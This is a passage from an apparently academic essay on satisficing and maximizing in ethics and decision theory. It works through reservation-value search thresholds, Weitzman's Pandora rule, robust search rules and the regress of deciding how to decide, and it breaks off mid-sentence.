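To count as "free", the better option must cost no extra money, take no extra time, thought or effort, carry no extra risk, and do no damage to a useful habit. Otherwise a person with Solon's reason could appear to be settling for less without a reason when she is really protecting such a habit. If accepting the better option would not weaken her habit of moderation, Solon's reason gives her no grounds for refusing it.

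The drawbacks of switching to another option can also be easy to overlook. *We Are Optimizers* discusses an example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was on holiday on the Italian Riviera when she had the chance to go to Rome. She would have been happier there, but she stayed because she was content where she was. But the journey could have cancelled the gain. Suppose she had seven days left, and a day on the Riviera was worth 10 units of enjoyment and a day in Rome 12. If the journey took a day and the hassle took away 2 units, Rome would give her 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 units, the same as staying (7 × 10). Greenspan may not have thought of it this way, but the example can't show that she was right to decline something better until someone has ruled out such drawbacks.

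A permission that survives the test may not depend on the option being good enough. *How to think about satisficing* (Tucker 2016) describes people who submaximize with a motive. They aim to do as much good as they can, but choose a worse option because something else counts against the best one. The best option might violate someone's rights or neglect the person's own family. Suppose the agency had promised to build on the 8,200-patient site before the landowner wrote. It might be right to keep its promise even though the better site was free, but the justification would be that the promise was important enough. The promise might still bind the agency if the site could serve only 6,500 patients, below its threshold of 7,000.

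A second step in the test is therefore to remove any independent reason of this sort. If the permission survives, it must be because the option is good enough. Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for this kind of choice, in which the agent's ultimate aim is only to secure enough of some good.

The couch case, from Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), already meets both conditions, because the agent loses nothing by staying put and has no independent reason to get up. The table shows what each view implies in both examples, where the satisficer with no further reason has thresholds of 7,000 patients and 20 units.

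| Reason for settling | Stop at 8,200 patients when another survey costs 200 | Build for 8,200 when a site for 9,000 is known and free | Get up and reduce 100 units to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save computation | permitted | not permitted | not permitted |
| To cultivate moderation | permitted | not permitted | not permitted |
| An independent motive | permitted | only with a strong enough motive, such as a promise | not permitted, since she has no such motive |
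| No further reason | permitted | permitted | permitted |

The test shows what a permission depends on, but it can't by itself settle whether the permission is genuine. Slote thinks some permissions do survive it. In his 1985 lectures, he imagines a house seller who receives a firm offer that she considers good enough. The buyer thinks she is away and doesn't expect an answer for several days, so she could wait for a better offer without risk. She accepts at once anyway, and Slote finds this reasonable. Schmidtz doubts that such judgements are reliable. In real housing markets, people who turn down a satisfactory offer may end up with nothing, and accepting seems sensible because of that danger. Readers' intuitions may still respond to the danger even when the example stipulates that the seller doesn't face it.

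### Slote's reply

Slote answers thesis B by denying that a rational choice always requires a reason for preferring one option to another. Someone choosing between two equally good staircases can rationally take the one on the left. This example isn't enough to defend satisficing, because neither staircase is better. When one option is better, there is a reason to choose it, and the satisficer has to explain why she may ignore that reason.

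Slote's main argument is that a moderate person does have a reason to decline the better option, because it is much more than she needs. A person who always optimizes won't be moved by this reason, but Slote sees nothing odd in that, since egoists aren't moved by reasons to help others either. For example, many people offered one or two free copies of the morning paper would take only one, even if the second would be no trouble to carry and nobody else wanted it. They would be equally well off either way, so he concludes that lack of need can be a reason in its own right.

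An opponent could accept this and say that lack of need only breaks ties. Slote replies that this would be an unstable compromise, like Sidgwick's use of equality to decide between two acts only when they produce the same total happiness. Slote thinks that if lack of need counts at all, it should sometimes outweigh a gain in well-being. But a reason can have some weight without enough to outweigh a substantial benefit, and the newspaper example doesn't show how much weight lack of need has.

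*We Are Optimizers* objects that if reasons depend on what a person happens to care about, almost any choice will count as rational. A man going blind from overwork could justify carrying on because only the greatest possible wealth would satisfy him. Slote does set some limits. He says rational satisficing requires a reasonable sense of when one has enough, and that people can be too easily contented, but he leaves open how to tell when they are.

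Slote also concedes that if a seller has firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 for her house at the same time, he sees no reason for her not to take the higher one. Accepting more money when it is offered doesn't seem grasping, as holding out for it can, and she may well need the extra $10,000 one day. He contrasts her with a person in a fairy tale who can wish for enough money to live comfortably for life and knows that he will never need more. Slote therefore agrees with Tenenbaum and Schmidtz about the simultaneous offers, but still disagrees with them about the wish and the afternoon snack.

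Tucker thinks this makes Slote's moderate person closer to someone who submaximizes with a motive. She has a standing reason to choose what is best for her, but not needing it counts against choosing it. If so, Slote has not shown that being good enough is sufficient by itself.

Lack of need is also a poor justification for the agency. The director may not need a better clinic, but the 800 additional patients need treatment. Slote's second reason for moderation is that a person's present situation is already satisfactory, but the director has no clinic yet to be satisfied with. In the couch case, the same reason would favour staying on the couch. In the lectures, Slote extends satisficing to morality and suggests that an act may be acceptable if its consequences are very good and close enough to the best available. That would rule out reducing 100 units to 20 but still allow smaller losses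 for no reason.

Tucker offers a defence that doesn't depend on lack of need. He argues that a reason can justify a choice, making it acceptable unless something else counts against it, or require a choice, making it unacceptable to choose otherwise without a competing reason. Pettit's objection assumes that the reason to prefer a better option always requires people to choose it. Tucker suggests that it does so only when the alternative falls below the threshold, and that otherwise it merely justifies choosing the better option, so a person may ignore it.

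Suppose someone can choose a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being or one with 9,000,001. On Tucker's proposal, she may choose either, because nine million units are reason enough to choose a life that contains them. And if all she ultimately wants is at least nine million units, either life achieves that end. Tucker thinks critics have simply assumed that this is impossible.

This does weaken thesis B, because it describes a consistent position on which a person may take the worse option for no further reason. But consistency alone doesn't make the position plausible. If 20 units are good enough in the couch case, the proposal permits the agent to get up and destroy the other 80. An account of how reasons could permit this doesn't answer someone who finds it morally unacceptable. Tucker himself claims only a stalemate, with no good arguments on either side.

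Dreier (2004), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, traces the difficulty to the word "good." If calling an outcome "better" partly means that people should aim for it, both rational and ethical satisficing risk making no sense, because they allow someone to aim for a worse outcome. Slote avoids part of this problem by judging results separately from acts. A moderate person can believe that great wealth would leave him better off and also that choosing moderate wealth was the best thing to do, much as someone who sacrifices herself for others can believe she acted for the best. Mark van Roojen's *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought* moves further away from consequentialism. It defends satisficing that doesn't also maximize by arguing that some reasons for acting are not about maximizing value of any kind.

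Few philosophers have sided with Slote, and Tenenbaum notes that Slote has since changed his view. *We Are Optimizers* quotes a review by Goldman, who thought that everyone accepted instrumental satisficing and that the stronger thesis "seems clearly false."

### What the instrumental view gives up

The best-known objections to satisficing consequentialism involve someone who could do better without extra effort or sacrifice. Achilles could type a higher number, Mary could throw the heavy sandbag, and Bradley's agent could stay on the couch. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, says the theory is unpopular because it permits such gratuitously suboptimal behaviour. None of these cases counts against instrumental satisficing, which doesn't permit people to turn down a better option that they know about and could take without extra effort or sacrifice.

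A person with Solon's reason is a little more open to criticism, because her habit of moderation may lead her to turn down something better when taking it wouldn't have harmed the habit. A maximizing consequentialist can say that the habit is worth having but that this refusal was still wrong. A maximizer can't defend the refusal as Slote would, by saying that the result was good enough.

The instrumental view avoids the objections by keeping the maximizing criterion of rightness, but that also stops it from doing what Slote wanted satisficing to do. Suppose a woman wants to give money to charity. Once she has found a good charity, she may stop comparing if further comparison would probably lose more good than it gained. But she isn't permitted to decide that she has given enough and spend the rest at the pub, unless an evening there will help her do more good later. If giving more would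 do more good overall, it is her duty, so it can't also go beyond her duty. The demandingness objection therefore applies to the instrumental view just as it does to any other maximizing view.

Whether she may stop searching also depends on the resources another search would use. The agency could settle for 8,200 patients because another survey would have used resources equivalent to 200 patients and gained 162 on average. If a survey used the equivalent of only 100 patients, the agency would have to keep searching.

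## Setting the threshold from the cost of search

The agency was right to stop searching at 8,200 patients, but if its best site had offered only 7,000, it should have continued. The next site would have had a 30% chance of being better, and a better site would have added 1,500 patients on average. The expected gain was therefore 0.3 × 1,500, or 450 patients, well above the 200 that a survey cost. At some value between 7,000 and 8,200, the expected gain from another survey equals its cost. Economists call this value the reservation value, or reservation price. An agency that wants only to treat as many patients as possible should search until it has a site above this value, so a maximizing aim can produce a good-enough standard.

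### Deriving the reservation value

Let y be the value of the best option in hand, X the unknown value of the next option, and c the cost of finding out X. If X is higher than y, the searcher gains the difference, X − y. Otherwise she keeps y and gains nothing. Her expected gain from one more draw is the average of these results, E[max(X − y, 0)].

The better the option in hand, the smaller this gain, because fewer draws beat it and those that do beat it by less. The cost of a draw stays the same. The reservation value, z, is the point at which the two are equal:

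c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The left side is the cost of examining one more option. The right side is the probability that the next option exceeds z, multiplied by the average amount by which it exceeds z when it does.

For the clinic, let 1 stand for 10,000 patients, so that every site value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that a site beats z is 1 − z. On average, a site that beats z lies halfway between z and 1, so the average margin is (1 − z)/2. Setting the product of the two equal to c gives (1 − z)²/2 = c, so z = 1 − √(2c).

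If each survey means 200 fewer patients served, c is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.8, or 8,000 patients. One site in five reaches it, so the agency can expect to assess five. With a loss of only 50 patients per survey, c would be 0.005, the threshold would be 9,000 patients, and the agency could expect to assess ten sites. The table compares these thresholds with others. Its figures are averages for an agency that never runs out of sites.

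| Cost of one survey | Threshold | Sites assessed | Patients treated | Total fees | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7,000 | 3.3 | 8,500 | 667 | 7,833 |
| 200 | 8,000 | 5 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 200 | 9,000 | 10 | 9,500 | 2,000 | 7,500 |
| 50 | 8,000 | 5 | 9,000 | 250 | 8,750 |
| 50 | 9,000 | 10 | 9,500 | 500 | 9,000 |
| 50 | 9,500 | 20 | 9,750 | 1,000 | 8,750 |

At each search cost, the best threshold equals the net result it produces. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on stopping problems, explains why with a house seller who can't go back to an offer she has refused. Refusing an offer puts her back where she started, apart from the costs she has already paid, so she should refuse it only if it is worth less than she can expect from a fresh search. Her threshold is therefore the value of a fresh search. Being able to go back wouldn't help her, because an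 offer that was too low to accept when it arrived is still too low even if the next one is lower.

The derivation compares stopping with taking exactly one more draw, although a searcher might take several. Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, shows why this is enough by working backwards from the end of the search. If one site remains, the agency should assess it only if its best site so far is worth less than z. If two remain and the best so far is below z, one more survey is worth its fee whatever the agency does afterwards. If the best so far is above z, it will still be above z after another survey, so the agency would stop there, and a single survey isn't worth its fee. The same reasoning applies to any number of remaining sites, so the threshold doesn't depend on how many there are. With only twenty sites, the agency's threshold is still 8,000, and its expected net result is about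 four patients lower than in the table.

If an agency accepts a site that would treat 8,500 patients after five surveys, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the other fifteen sites would treat more. But the agency doesn't know which one, and the next survey would gain only about 110 patients on average, for a fee equivalent to treating 200.

### Options that differ in cost and spread

So far every unexamined site has looked the same. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, considered a searcher, Pandora, who faces closed boxes that differ in opening cost, delay and range of possible rewards. She will keep only the best reward she finds. Weitzman proved that she needs just one number for each box, its reservation value, which depends on nothing outside that box. She should open the box with the highest reservation value first, and stop when the best reward she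 has found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

His example is a research department looking for a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one, and the interest rate is 10% per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 (20% chance) or 0 (80% chance) |
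| Expected value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |

The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer and has a higher average saving. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

The department should try omega first because it can still turn to alpha if omega fails. If omega succeeds, the department saves 240 and never has to pay for alpha. If it starts with alpha and saves 100, it should stop there and give up its chance of 240. If alpha saves only 55, omega is barely worth trying, and the department then pays for both. Weitzman's formula, which also allows for delay, gives reservation values of about 58 for omega and about 56 for alpha.

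For a given search cost, a box's reservation value depends only on how likely the box is to beat that value and by how much, so how bad the poor outcomes are doesn't matter. Suppose one site has an 80% chance of being suitable for a clinic that treats 5,000 patients, and another has a 40% chance of being suitable for one that treats 10,000. Surveying either site means treating 200 fewer patients, and an unsuitable site is worth nothing. Both sites have an expected net value of 3,800 patients. The reservation value of an all-or-nothing gamble like these is the prize minus the ratio of the search cost to the chance of success. That is 4,750 for the safer site and 9,500 for the riskier one, so the agency should survey the riskier site first.

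When options differ, the standard for stopping also falls during the search, because the searcher examines the most promising ones first. Simon's chooser lowers his aspiration level after disappointing results, whereas Pandora lowers her standard on the same schedule however good or bad the rewards turn out to be. When the sites all look alike in advance, she doesn't lower it at all, even after ten bad surveys in a row.

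She can ignore the bad surveys only under Weitzman's assumptions that she knows the probabilities from the start and that one box reveals nothing about another. If nearby sites share a flood plain, one bad survey is evidence against the rest. Weitzman also assumed that she opens boxes one at a time, can return to any reward she has found, collects nothing until she stops, cares only about expected value, and has no deadline or limit on how many boxes she can open. He warned that the rule's optimality depends on these simplifications "more crucially than might be supposed." For example, if the research department could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha.

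Later work supports the warning. An agency might build on a site without surveying it, which Pandora's rule doesn't allow. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard when searchers have this option, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. They also found an efficient way to get within any chosen percentage of the best expected result. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, considered searchers who benefit from everything they find, such as a student who learns something from each course she tries before choosing a major. They showed that a generalized version of the rule is optimal for all costs and probabilities only if the problem can be restated as one of Weitzman's.

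### Schmidtz on the two stopping rules

Schmidtz's distinction between satisficers and "subtle optimizers" suggests that setting the threshold from the cost of search may not be satisficing. A subtle optimizer stops when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by the benefit of finding it, is less than the cost of looking further. If "benefit" means the improvement over the current option, this is the reservation-value test. Schmidtz argues that even if a satisficer stops at the same option, she does so for a different reason and needs different information, so neither rule reduces to the other.

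He is right about the procedures, but a calculation can still justify a satisficer's threshold. The agency's analysts could calculate a threshold of 8,000 once and give it to a surveyor, who then stops at the first site that reaches it. She doesn't need to know anything about probabilities, and she stops because the site is good enough. The analysts can explain why they chose 8,000 rather than 6,000 by citing the cost of surveys and the likely quality of the remaining sites.

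Schmidtz's other complaint is harder to answer, because the analysts may not have the information either. A shopper could keep trying brands of toothpaste until another trial would cost more than she was likely to gain from it. To find that point, she would need to know how likely she was to find a better brand, which isn't worth investigating for the sake of toothpaste. Schmidtz argues that if she aimed to stop at roughly the right point instead, she would be satisficing about when to stop. In 1961 the economist George Stigler analysed shopping for a used car by setting the cost of search equal to its marginal return. Simon similarly objected that the buyer would have to estimate both quantities in a situation already too complex for her to optimize.

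An agency that is right about the range of site values loses little by being careless with the arithmetic, but one that is wrong about the range can lose much more. If each survey fee is equivalent to treating 200 patients, any threshold from 6,000 to 9,000 gives an expected net result of at least 7,500, which is 94% of the maximum. Suppose instead that no site in the district could treat more than 7,000 patients, and that all values up to that limit are equally likely. An agency that insisted on 8,000 would survey all twenty sites, spend the equivalent of 4,000 patients on fees and end up with a net result of about 2,670. The correct threshold, about 5,330, would have given a net result of about 5,330, twice as much.

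People's actual thresholds seem to follow the theory only in part. Dean describes an experiment in which participants chose among sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and received the value of the sum they chose. They broadly behaved like satisficers, examining the sums one after another and stopping when they found one that was high enough. With ten sums to choose from, making the sums longer lowered the estimated threshold from 9.5 to 6.4, as one would expect if longer sums take more effort to check. But for the shorter sums, increasing the number of options from ten to forty raised the threshold from 9.5 to 15.5, although in the theory the number of options makes no difference.

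### Searching without knowing the probabilities

An agency that started with a threshold of 8,000 and lowered it after a few poor surveys would have avoided most of the loss in the poor district. Used-car dealers use a similar method. In a study of the online market reported by Artinger and colleagues, nearly all dealers began with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Dealers with more competitors nearby waited less time before each cut, which suggests they had adapted the method to local conditions. The method requires no probabilities, but it guarantees nothing about how well the seller will do.

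A searcher who starts with some beliefs about the possible distributions could instead revise them after each draw and calculate whether it is best to stop. This is much harder than using a fixed threshold. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) notes that each draw affects both the best option found so far and the searcher's expectations about future draws. Finding a site for 8,500 patients might make the agency more inclined to stop, because the site is good, or less inclined, because it suggests that the district is better than the agency thought. Simple thresholds remain optimal under some conditions, such as when the expected gain from another draw never rises as the searcher learns more. In general, though, a single reservation value isn't enough.

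Another approach is to look for a rule that does reasonably well whatever the probabilities are. In *Robust Sequential Search*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020) studied a searcher who has a fallback option and can return to earlier finds, and for whom the drawback of searching is delay. For each set of starting beliefs, they compared a rule's expected payoff with the best expected payoff possible under those beliefs. A rule's score is the lowest ratio of the first payoff to the second across all possible beliefs and at every point in the search.

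Every ordinary threshold rule can score very badly on this test. Suppose a searcher draws one worthless option after another. If her rule makes her stop after the tenth, the eleventh might have been extremely valuable. If it never makes her stop, and every option is worthless, she wastes her fallback. No deterministic rule can guarantee more than she would get by not searching, so the best rules leave the decision partly to chance. For instance, if each round of delay reduces the value of everything by 10%, she can stop with a probability of one in eleven after each draw.

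A rule of this kind guarantees at least a quarter of the best expected payoff in any environment. It guarantees half if the options can take only two values, high and low, even if the searcher doesn't know the high value. If she knows a limit on how good any option can be, the guarantee rises to two-thirds when her fallback is worth at least a sixth of that limit, and to three-quarters when it is worth at least a third. An agency that could already treat 3,400 patients at an existing site, and knew that no site could treat more than 10,000, could therefore secure three-quarters of the best expected result without knowing anything else about the alternatives.

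These are guarantees for the worst case, and a searcher with even rough knowledge should usually do better. The result also changes the role of satisficing, since the searcher now settles for a rule that is good enough under every set of beliefs instead of seeking the best possible rule. *Robust Sequential Search* attributes the difficulty of the problem to the demand for the "very highest" payoff, and finds that the problem becomes manageable when the target is only "relatively high".

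A searcher who knows the general shape of the distribution but not its details can do better still. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, applied Weitzman's rule to language models. A common way to improve a model's answer is to generate a fixed number of answers, score each with a second model and keep the best. They instead treated each answer as a box and the computing it required as the cost of opening it. Their method uses the scores so far to estimate the highest plausible reservation value, and stops when the best score exceeds it. The estimate is deliberately high early on, so that a few unlucky draws don't end the search. In tests on two collections of prompts, the method matched the quality of the fixed-number approach with 15–35% fewer answers on average.

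They proved that the method performs nearly as well as a searcher who knows the distribution, provided that the true distribution belongs to a suitable known family. If the distribution could be anything, no rule can keep the shortfall below a fixed amount in every case. Robust rules avoid the need for a known family by guaranteeing only a fraction of the best result.

### What the threshold takes as given

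A reservation value follows from a scale of value, the cost of a search and beliefs about what the search might find, so it is not arbitrary. Two agencies that agree on all three inputs must set the same threshold, and an agency that wants a different figure has to say which input it would change. An instrumental satisficer can therefore calculate her threshold, whereas Hurka, Rogers and Weber left the height of their moral thresholds largely to intuition.

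The inputs have to come from outside the calculation. The scale must measure how much better one option is than another, because a ranking isn't enough to set the threshold. Suppose the agency decides that patients beyond the first 6,000 at any site count only half as much, because they could easily reach another clinic. The sites keep the same order, but the threshold falls from 8,000 patients to about 7,170, since finding a larger site is now worth less. Kalayci and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem, because scores in their experiments varied so much between prompts that the same score could be excellent for one and poor for another. They therefore measured each answer against the top 1% of answers to the same prompt, and noted that users could choose a different benchmark.

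The cost of search has to be measured on the same scale as the benefits. This was easy for the agency, because surveys and treatment came out of one budget. If a longer search took up the director's evenings, someone would have to decide how many patients an evening was worth, the kind of comparison the two managers in Milwaukee could not make. Reasonable people can also hold different beliefs about the sites. An agency that thought no site could treat more than 7,000 patients would set its threshold at about 5,330 without miscalculating.

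Even with all three inputs settled, the formula sets a standard only for when to stop looking, not for how much good a person must do. If a survey is free, c is 0 and z is 1, so the agency should accept the survey unless it already has a site for 10,000 patients. The formula therefore can't supply a threshold for Slote's warrior, who could have made a larger wish at no cost.

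## Whether deciding how long to deliberate leads to a regress

Calculating a reservation value also takes time and money, and the formula leaves that cost out. Suppose the agency has always accepted the first site that would treat 7,000 patients. If each survey means treating 200 fewer patients, this habit gives an expected net result of about 7,833 patients, while the best threshold would give 8,000. An analyst who could find the best threshold would be worth a fee equivalent to treating 100 patients, but not 300. But the agency doesn't know how much she would improve on its habit, and that is part of what it would be paying her to find out. It could first hire a consultant to estimate the improvement, but then it would have to decide whether the consultant was worth his fee.

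Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, sets out the regress using someone who is deciding how much to save for retirement. In slightly expanded form, she faces these problems:

- D₀: She chooses an amount to save.
- D₁: She can also choose a way of settling the amount, such as a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast of her finances.
- D₂: She can also choose a way of deciding between the rule of thumb and the forecast.
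- D₃: She can also choose a way of making that decision, and so on.

D₁ seems to describe her situation better than D₀ because it includes the time and effort of working out how much to save. Each later problem improves on the one before it in the same way. But no problem includes the time and effort needed to deliberate about it, so there is no obvious place to stop.

Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that people in daily life stop deliberating at some finite point, and asks what would make stopping rational. If a threshold is justified only if someone chose it well, and that choice is justified only if they also chose well how to make it, then wherever the agency stops, it relies on something that nobody has justified.

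### Whether satisficing stops it

Pettit appealed to this regress when he argued that a consequentialist can have good reason to satisfice. A maximizer who takes into account the time and effort of calculation has to find the best amount of calculation to do, which requires more calculation, and so on. A satisficer can take the first option that reaches her threshold without showing that it was best to stop there. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster similarly held that a person should at some level simply stop deliberating and act, and that satisficing makes this fully rational.

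Thorstad doesn't see how satisficing helps with the regress. Someone who acts without further deliberation is not guaranteed a satisfactory result. A satisficer also has to decide what aspiration level to set, in what order to examine options, and how to adjust the level as she learns more. People often deliberate about all of these, so the agency that wanted to know whether to hire an analyst has the same problem whether it aims to maximize or satisfice.

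A satisficer could reply that she also satisfices when choosing a threshold, by taking the first one that seems good enough. She would then need a standard for judging thresholds, and a way of choosing that standard. The regress stops if she starts with a threshold she never chose, such as last year's figure. But a maximizer can stop it in the same way, by using her usual method of calculation without asking whether a better one exists. In both cases the regress ends because the person acts on something she hasn't deliberated about.

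Satisficing does have a practical advantage here, because the agency can use one threshold for many sites, and in the clinic example a somewhat careless choice of threshold makes the outcome only slightly worse. But the size of that loss depends on the quality of the local sites and the price of surveys, and the same threshold can give very bad results in a poorer district. Pettit's argument gives the agency a reason to use some threshold, but it doesn't justify setting it at 7,000.

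### Whether optimizing undermines itself

Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000) better supports the idea that the regress is a special problem for maximizers. Mongin thinks an infinite regress is only sometimes an objection. In game theory, for example, the rules of a game are common knowledge if every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end, and nobody finds this absurd. For Mongin, a regress of decisions is harmless if every level from some point onwards recommends the same decision, and vicious if each level overturns the one below.

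Mongin tests optimization with a simple model, adapted from work he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988. A firm uses only labour, so its best level of output depends on the wage. It employs programmers to work out that level and pays them the same wage as its other workers. Mongin assumes that, other things being equal, a rule costs more to run if it includes more distinct decisions.

Suppose the firm should produce 100 units when the wage is low and 60 when it is high. The rule "100 if low, 60 if high" achieves this, but once the firm counts programming costs, it does better with "always 100" on a low-wage day and "always 60" on a high-wage day. Each gives the same output that day and is cheaper to run. To choose between these two rules according to the wage, the firm needs a higher-level rule that again has two possible results. By the same argument, the firm does better to replace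 that rule with a cheaper one, and so on at every level. Under Mongin's assumption, the regress settles down only if the best output is the same at every wage.

That is a very narrow condition. Thorstad notes that a procedure always recommending the same act is usually irrational, because it ignores evidence. Still, the model is less damaging to maximizers than it may appear. If all the simple rules cost the same to run, the higher levels keep changing which rule the firm should follow, but at every level it should still produce 100 units on a low-wage day. Mongin also points out that in his model the wage affects the costs at every level, and that the regress would change completely if it didn't. He describes the result as an argument, not an impossibility theorem.

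Mongin considers the reply that people can reason through only a few levels, so the higher levels don't matter. He thinks this leaves an economist who assumes optimization with a dilemma. If people optimize only up to level three, they may not really be optimizing. If they optimize at the higher levels without being aware of it, the economist has to assume costs at those levels, and the regress returns as a problem for the theory.

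Another reply is that every method of choice has the same difficulty. Mongin disagrees, and describes a routine that optimizes up to some level and, above that level, always keeps the rule already reached. This routine is designed to settle on a rule, although he admits that it may be "grossly inefficient." An agency that always surveys until it finds a site for 7,000 patients, and never reconsiders, would also settle on a rule, as would one that always builds on the first site it sees. Settling on a rule therefore shows that a method doesn't undermine itself, but not that its threshold is good.

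### Following the regress to its limit

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) tried to show that the regress does not undermine a theory on which people choose the best way of deciding. He begins with a puzzle that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, because the theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know. Yet computing the digit would be wasteful if it cost more than the prize was worth.

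Lipman solves the problem by treating people as uncertain about the consequences of what they know. In his example, a person can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. He can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime, so he gives some probability to each answer, even though one of them is logically impossible. Calculating lets him rule out the impossible one.

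Suppose he thinks the two answers equally likely. Either choice is then worth $100 on average, but learning the answer first would raise his expected payment to $150. He thinks the calculation is equally likely to cost $10 or $70, so on average it would leave him with $110. He could also make a $3 phone call to find out what the calculation would cost, and skip it if the cost was $70. This plan is worth $117 on average, so calling first is better than going straight to the calculation. But he may be unsure whether the person he calls will know the cost.

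Lipman models the regress in steps. He starts with the available acts and the person's uncertainty about them. He then adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, the person's uncertainty about those procedures, every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, and so on. He asks whether the process ever reaches a point where it adds nothing new.

Going through all the finite levels isn't generally enough. A person could plan to examine his doubts about the acts, then his doubts about the procedures for choosing them, and so on, and no finite level would contain the whole plan. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond the finite levels, using infinite numbers called transfinite ordinals. He proves that the construction eventually stops adding options, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can address. The model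 then includes every way the person could improve his view of his options. Lipman thinks the only sensible assumption is that the person takes whichever option he perceives to be best.

The person simply chooses, without having to think through any of these levels. The economist constructs them to describe how the choice looks to that person. This answers the objection that it is inconsistent to say people can't find the best act but can choose the best procedure, since the "best" procedure is only the one that seems best to them before they calculate.

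For the same reason, the proof does little to justify a threshold. Lipman takes the person's initial perceptions as given and allows that they may be far from correct. If the agency's director has a baseless hunch that 7,000 is the right figure and that further analysis would waste money, she fits the model. The proof also shows that a complete description of her options exists but not how to construct it, so an outsider couldn't use the proof to check her figure.

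Lin's answer relies less on the whole hierarchy. He thinks deliberation must end after finitely many steps, and that a person may justifiably stop when deliberating further about how to decide is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available acts. If the director has no particular reason to think hiring the analyst would gain more than the fee, she may go ahead with 7,000 without proving that stopping is best.

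This is a plausible account of why people may act before they have settled every question about method. But Lin's condition is easy to satisfy, since the benefits of further thought may not be obvious to someone who has hardly thought at all. If the director had started with a threshold of 6,500, she might have been equally justified in keeping it. The condition can therefore justify her in acting on her threshold without showing that the threshold is right.

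### Judging the act and the procedure separately

Thorstad connects the regress with a second puzzle, about how a sensible procedure can lead to a choice that looks irrational. Someone looking for a hotel room for a conference wants one that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. She rejects an excellent $100 room with a very good rewards programme because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely satisfactory room at the top of her price range.

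The $100 room was probably better by the hotel guest's own standards, and she would probably change her booking if someone pointed this out. Simon's house seller couldn't make this mistake, because she compares offers only by price. The guest has several aspirations and saves herself the work of weighing them against one another, so she saw the better room without working out that it was better.

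Thorstad distinguishes three ways of dealing with such cases. One is to weaken the standard for rational action, as Slote does, and say that the booking was rational because the room was good enough. Thorstad objects that people who discover this kind of mistake usually want to correct it, whereas a good-enough standard implies that they have nothing to correct. He also describes a mother who is so busy finding money for food and electricity that she takes out a loan she can't repay, and her family is evicted. Her attention went where she needed it most, but he still thinks she was wrong to take the loan. A defender of the weaker standard could agree, since eviction isn't a good enough outcome. But then the standard doesn't remove the conflict between her sensible way of thinking and the bad decision it produced.

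Another approach is to judge the act by the procedure that led to it. Simon wrote that "behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation." If satisficing was an appropriate way to choose a room, booking the room it selected was rational too. Thorstad calls this the orthodox view among people who study bounded rationality, and groups Lipman's model with it because theorists use the best option at the limit to justify everything that follows from it.

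Thorstad's objection uses a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. There is evidence that they notice the risk of error. It may still be sensible for them to trust quick answers in general, because checking every answer would take too much effort, and checking only some will let a few mistakes through. Thorstad wants to say that such a person has a reasonable policy about when to check, but that her reasoning on this occasion was bad and her answer irrational, which is not possible for someone who judges everything by the highest-level policy.

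Thorstad prefers to apply the same maximizing standard separately at each level. Booking the room was rational only if no other available booking had a higher expected value. Satisficing was rational only if no other way of choosing had a higher expected value, counting the time and effort of choosing. That time and effort do not affect which room is better, so the hotel guest may have chosen rationally how to search and still have booked the wrong room.

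This also changes the regress, because on Thorstad's view a person faces several decision problems, and each can have a solution without anyone solving them all together. She probably faces only the first few, because people can't respond to considerations at very high levels. If she did face a question about twelfth-order deliberation, the best answer might be not to do any. She also doesn't have to represent the problems in any detail. She may decide whether to think again by noticing how confident or uneasy she feels.

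Thorstad's view can justify a threshold. A threshold of 8,000 is right for the agency if using it has at least as high an expected value as using any other available procedure, and this can be true even if nobody has calculated it. The agency's habit of stopping at 7,000 has a lower expected net result, so it falls short of the standard unless the losses from changing it would outweigh the gains. The distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure works in the same way, and the maximizing criterion now applies to procedures as well as acts.

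A drawback is that the agency may be unable to tell whether its threshold meets the standard. Thorstad explains what would make the threshold correct, but someone still has to find it or start with it by luck. His view also implies that a person can choose how to think as well as anyone could expect and still act irrationally. Thorstad accepts this, and says that judgements about how people decide deserve at least as much attention as judgements about what they do.

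### Leaving the comparison to a designer

Computer scientists can also avoid the regress by choosing a program before the machine has to act. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian argue that perfect rationality is an unsuitable goal for artificial intelligence because no real machine can achieve it. They propose bounded optimality instead. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and environment if no other program the machine can run has a higher expected value in that environment.

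Suppose the agency gives its surveyor a simple device that tells her after each survey whether to stop. The designer can install any of these programs:

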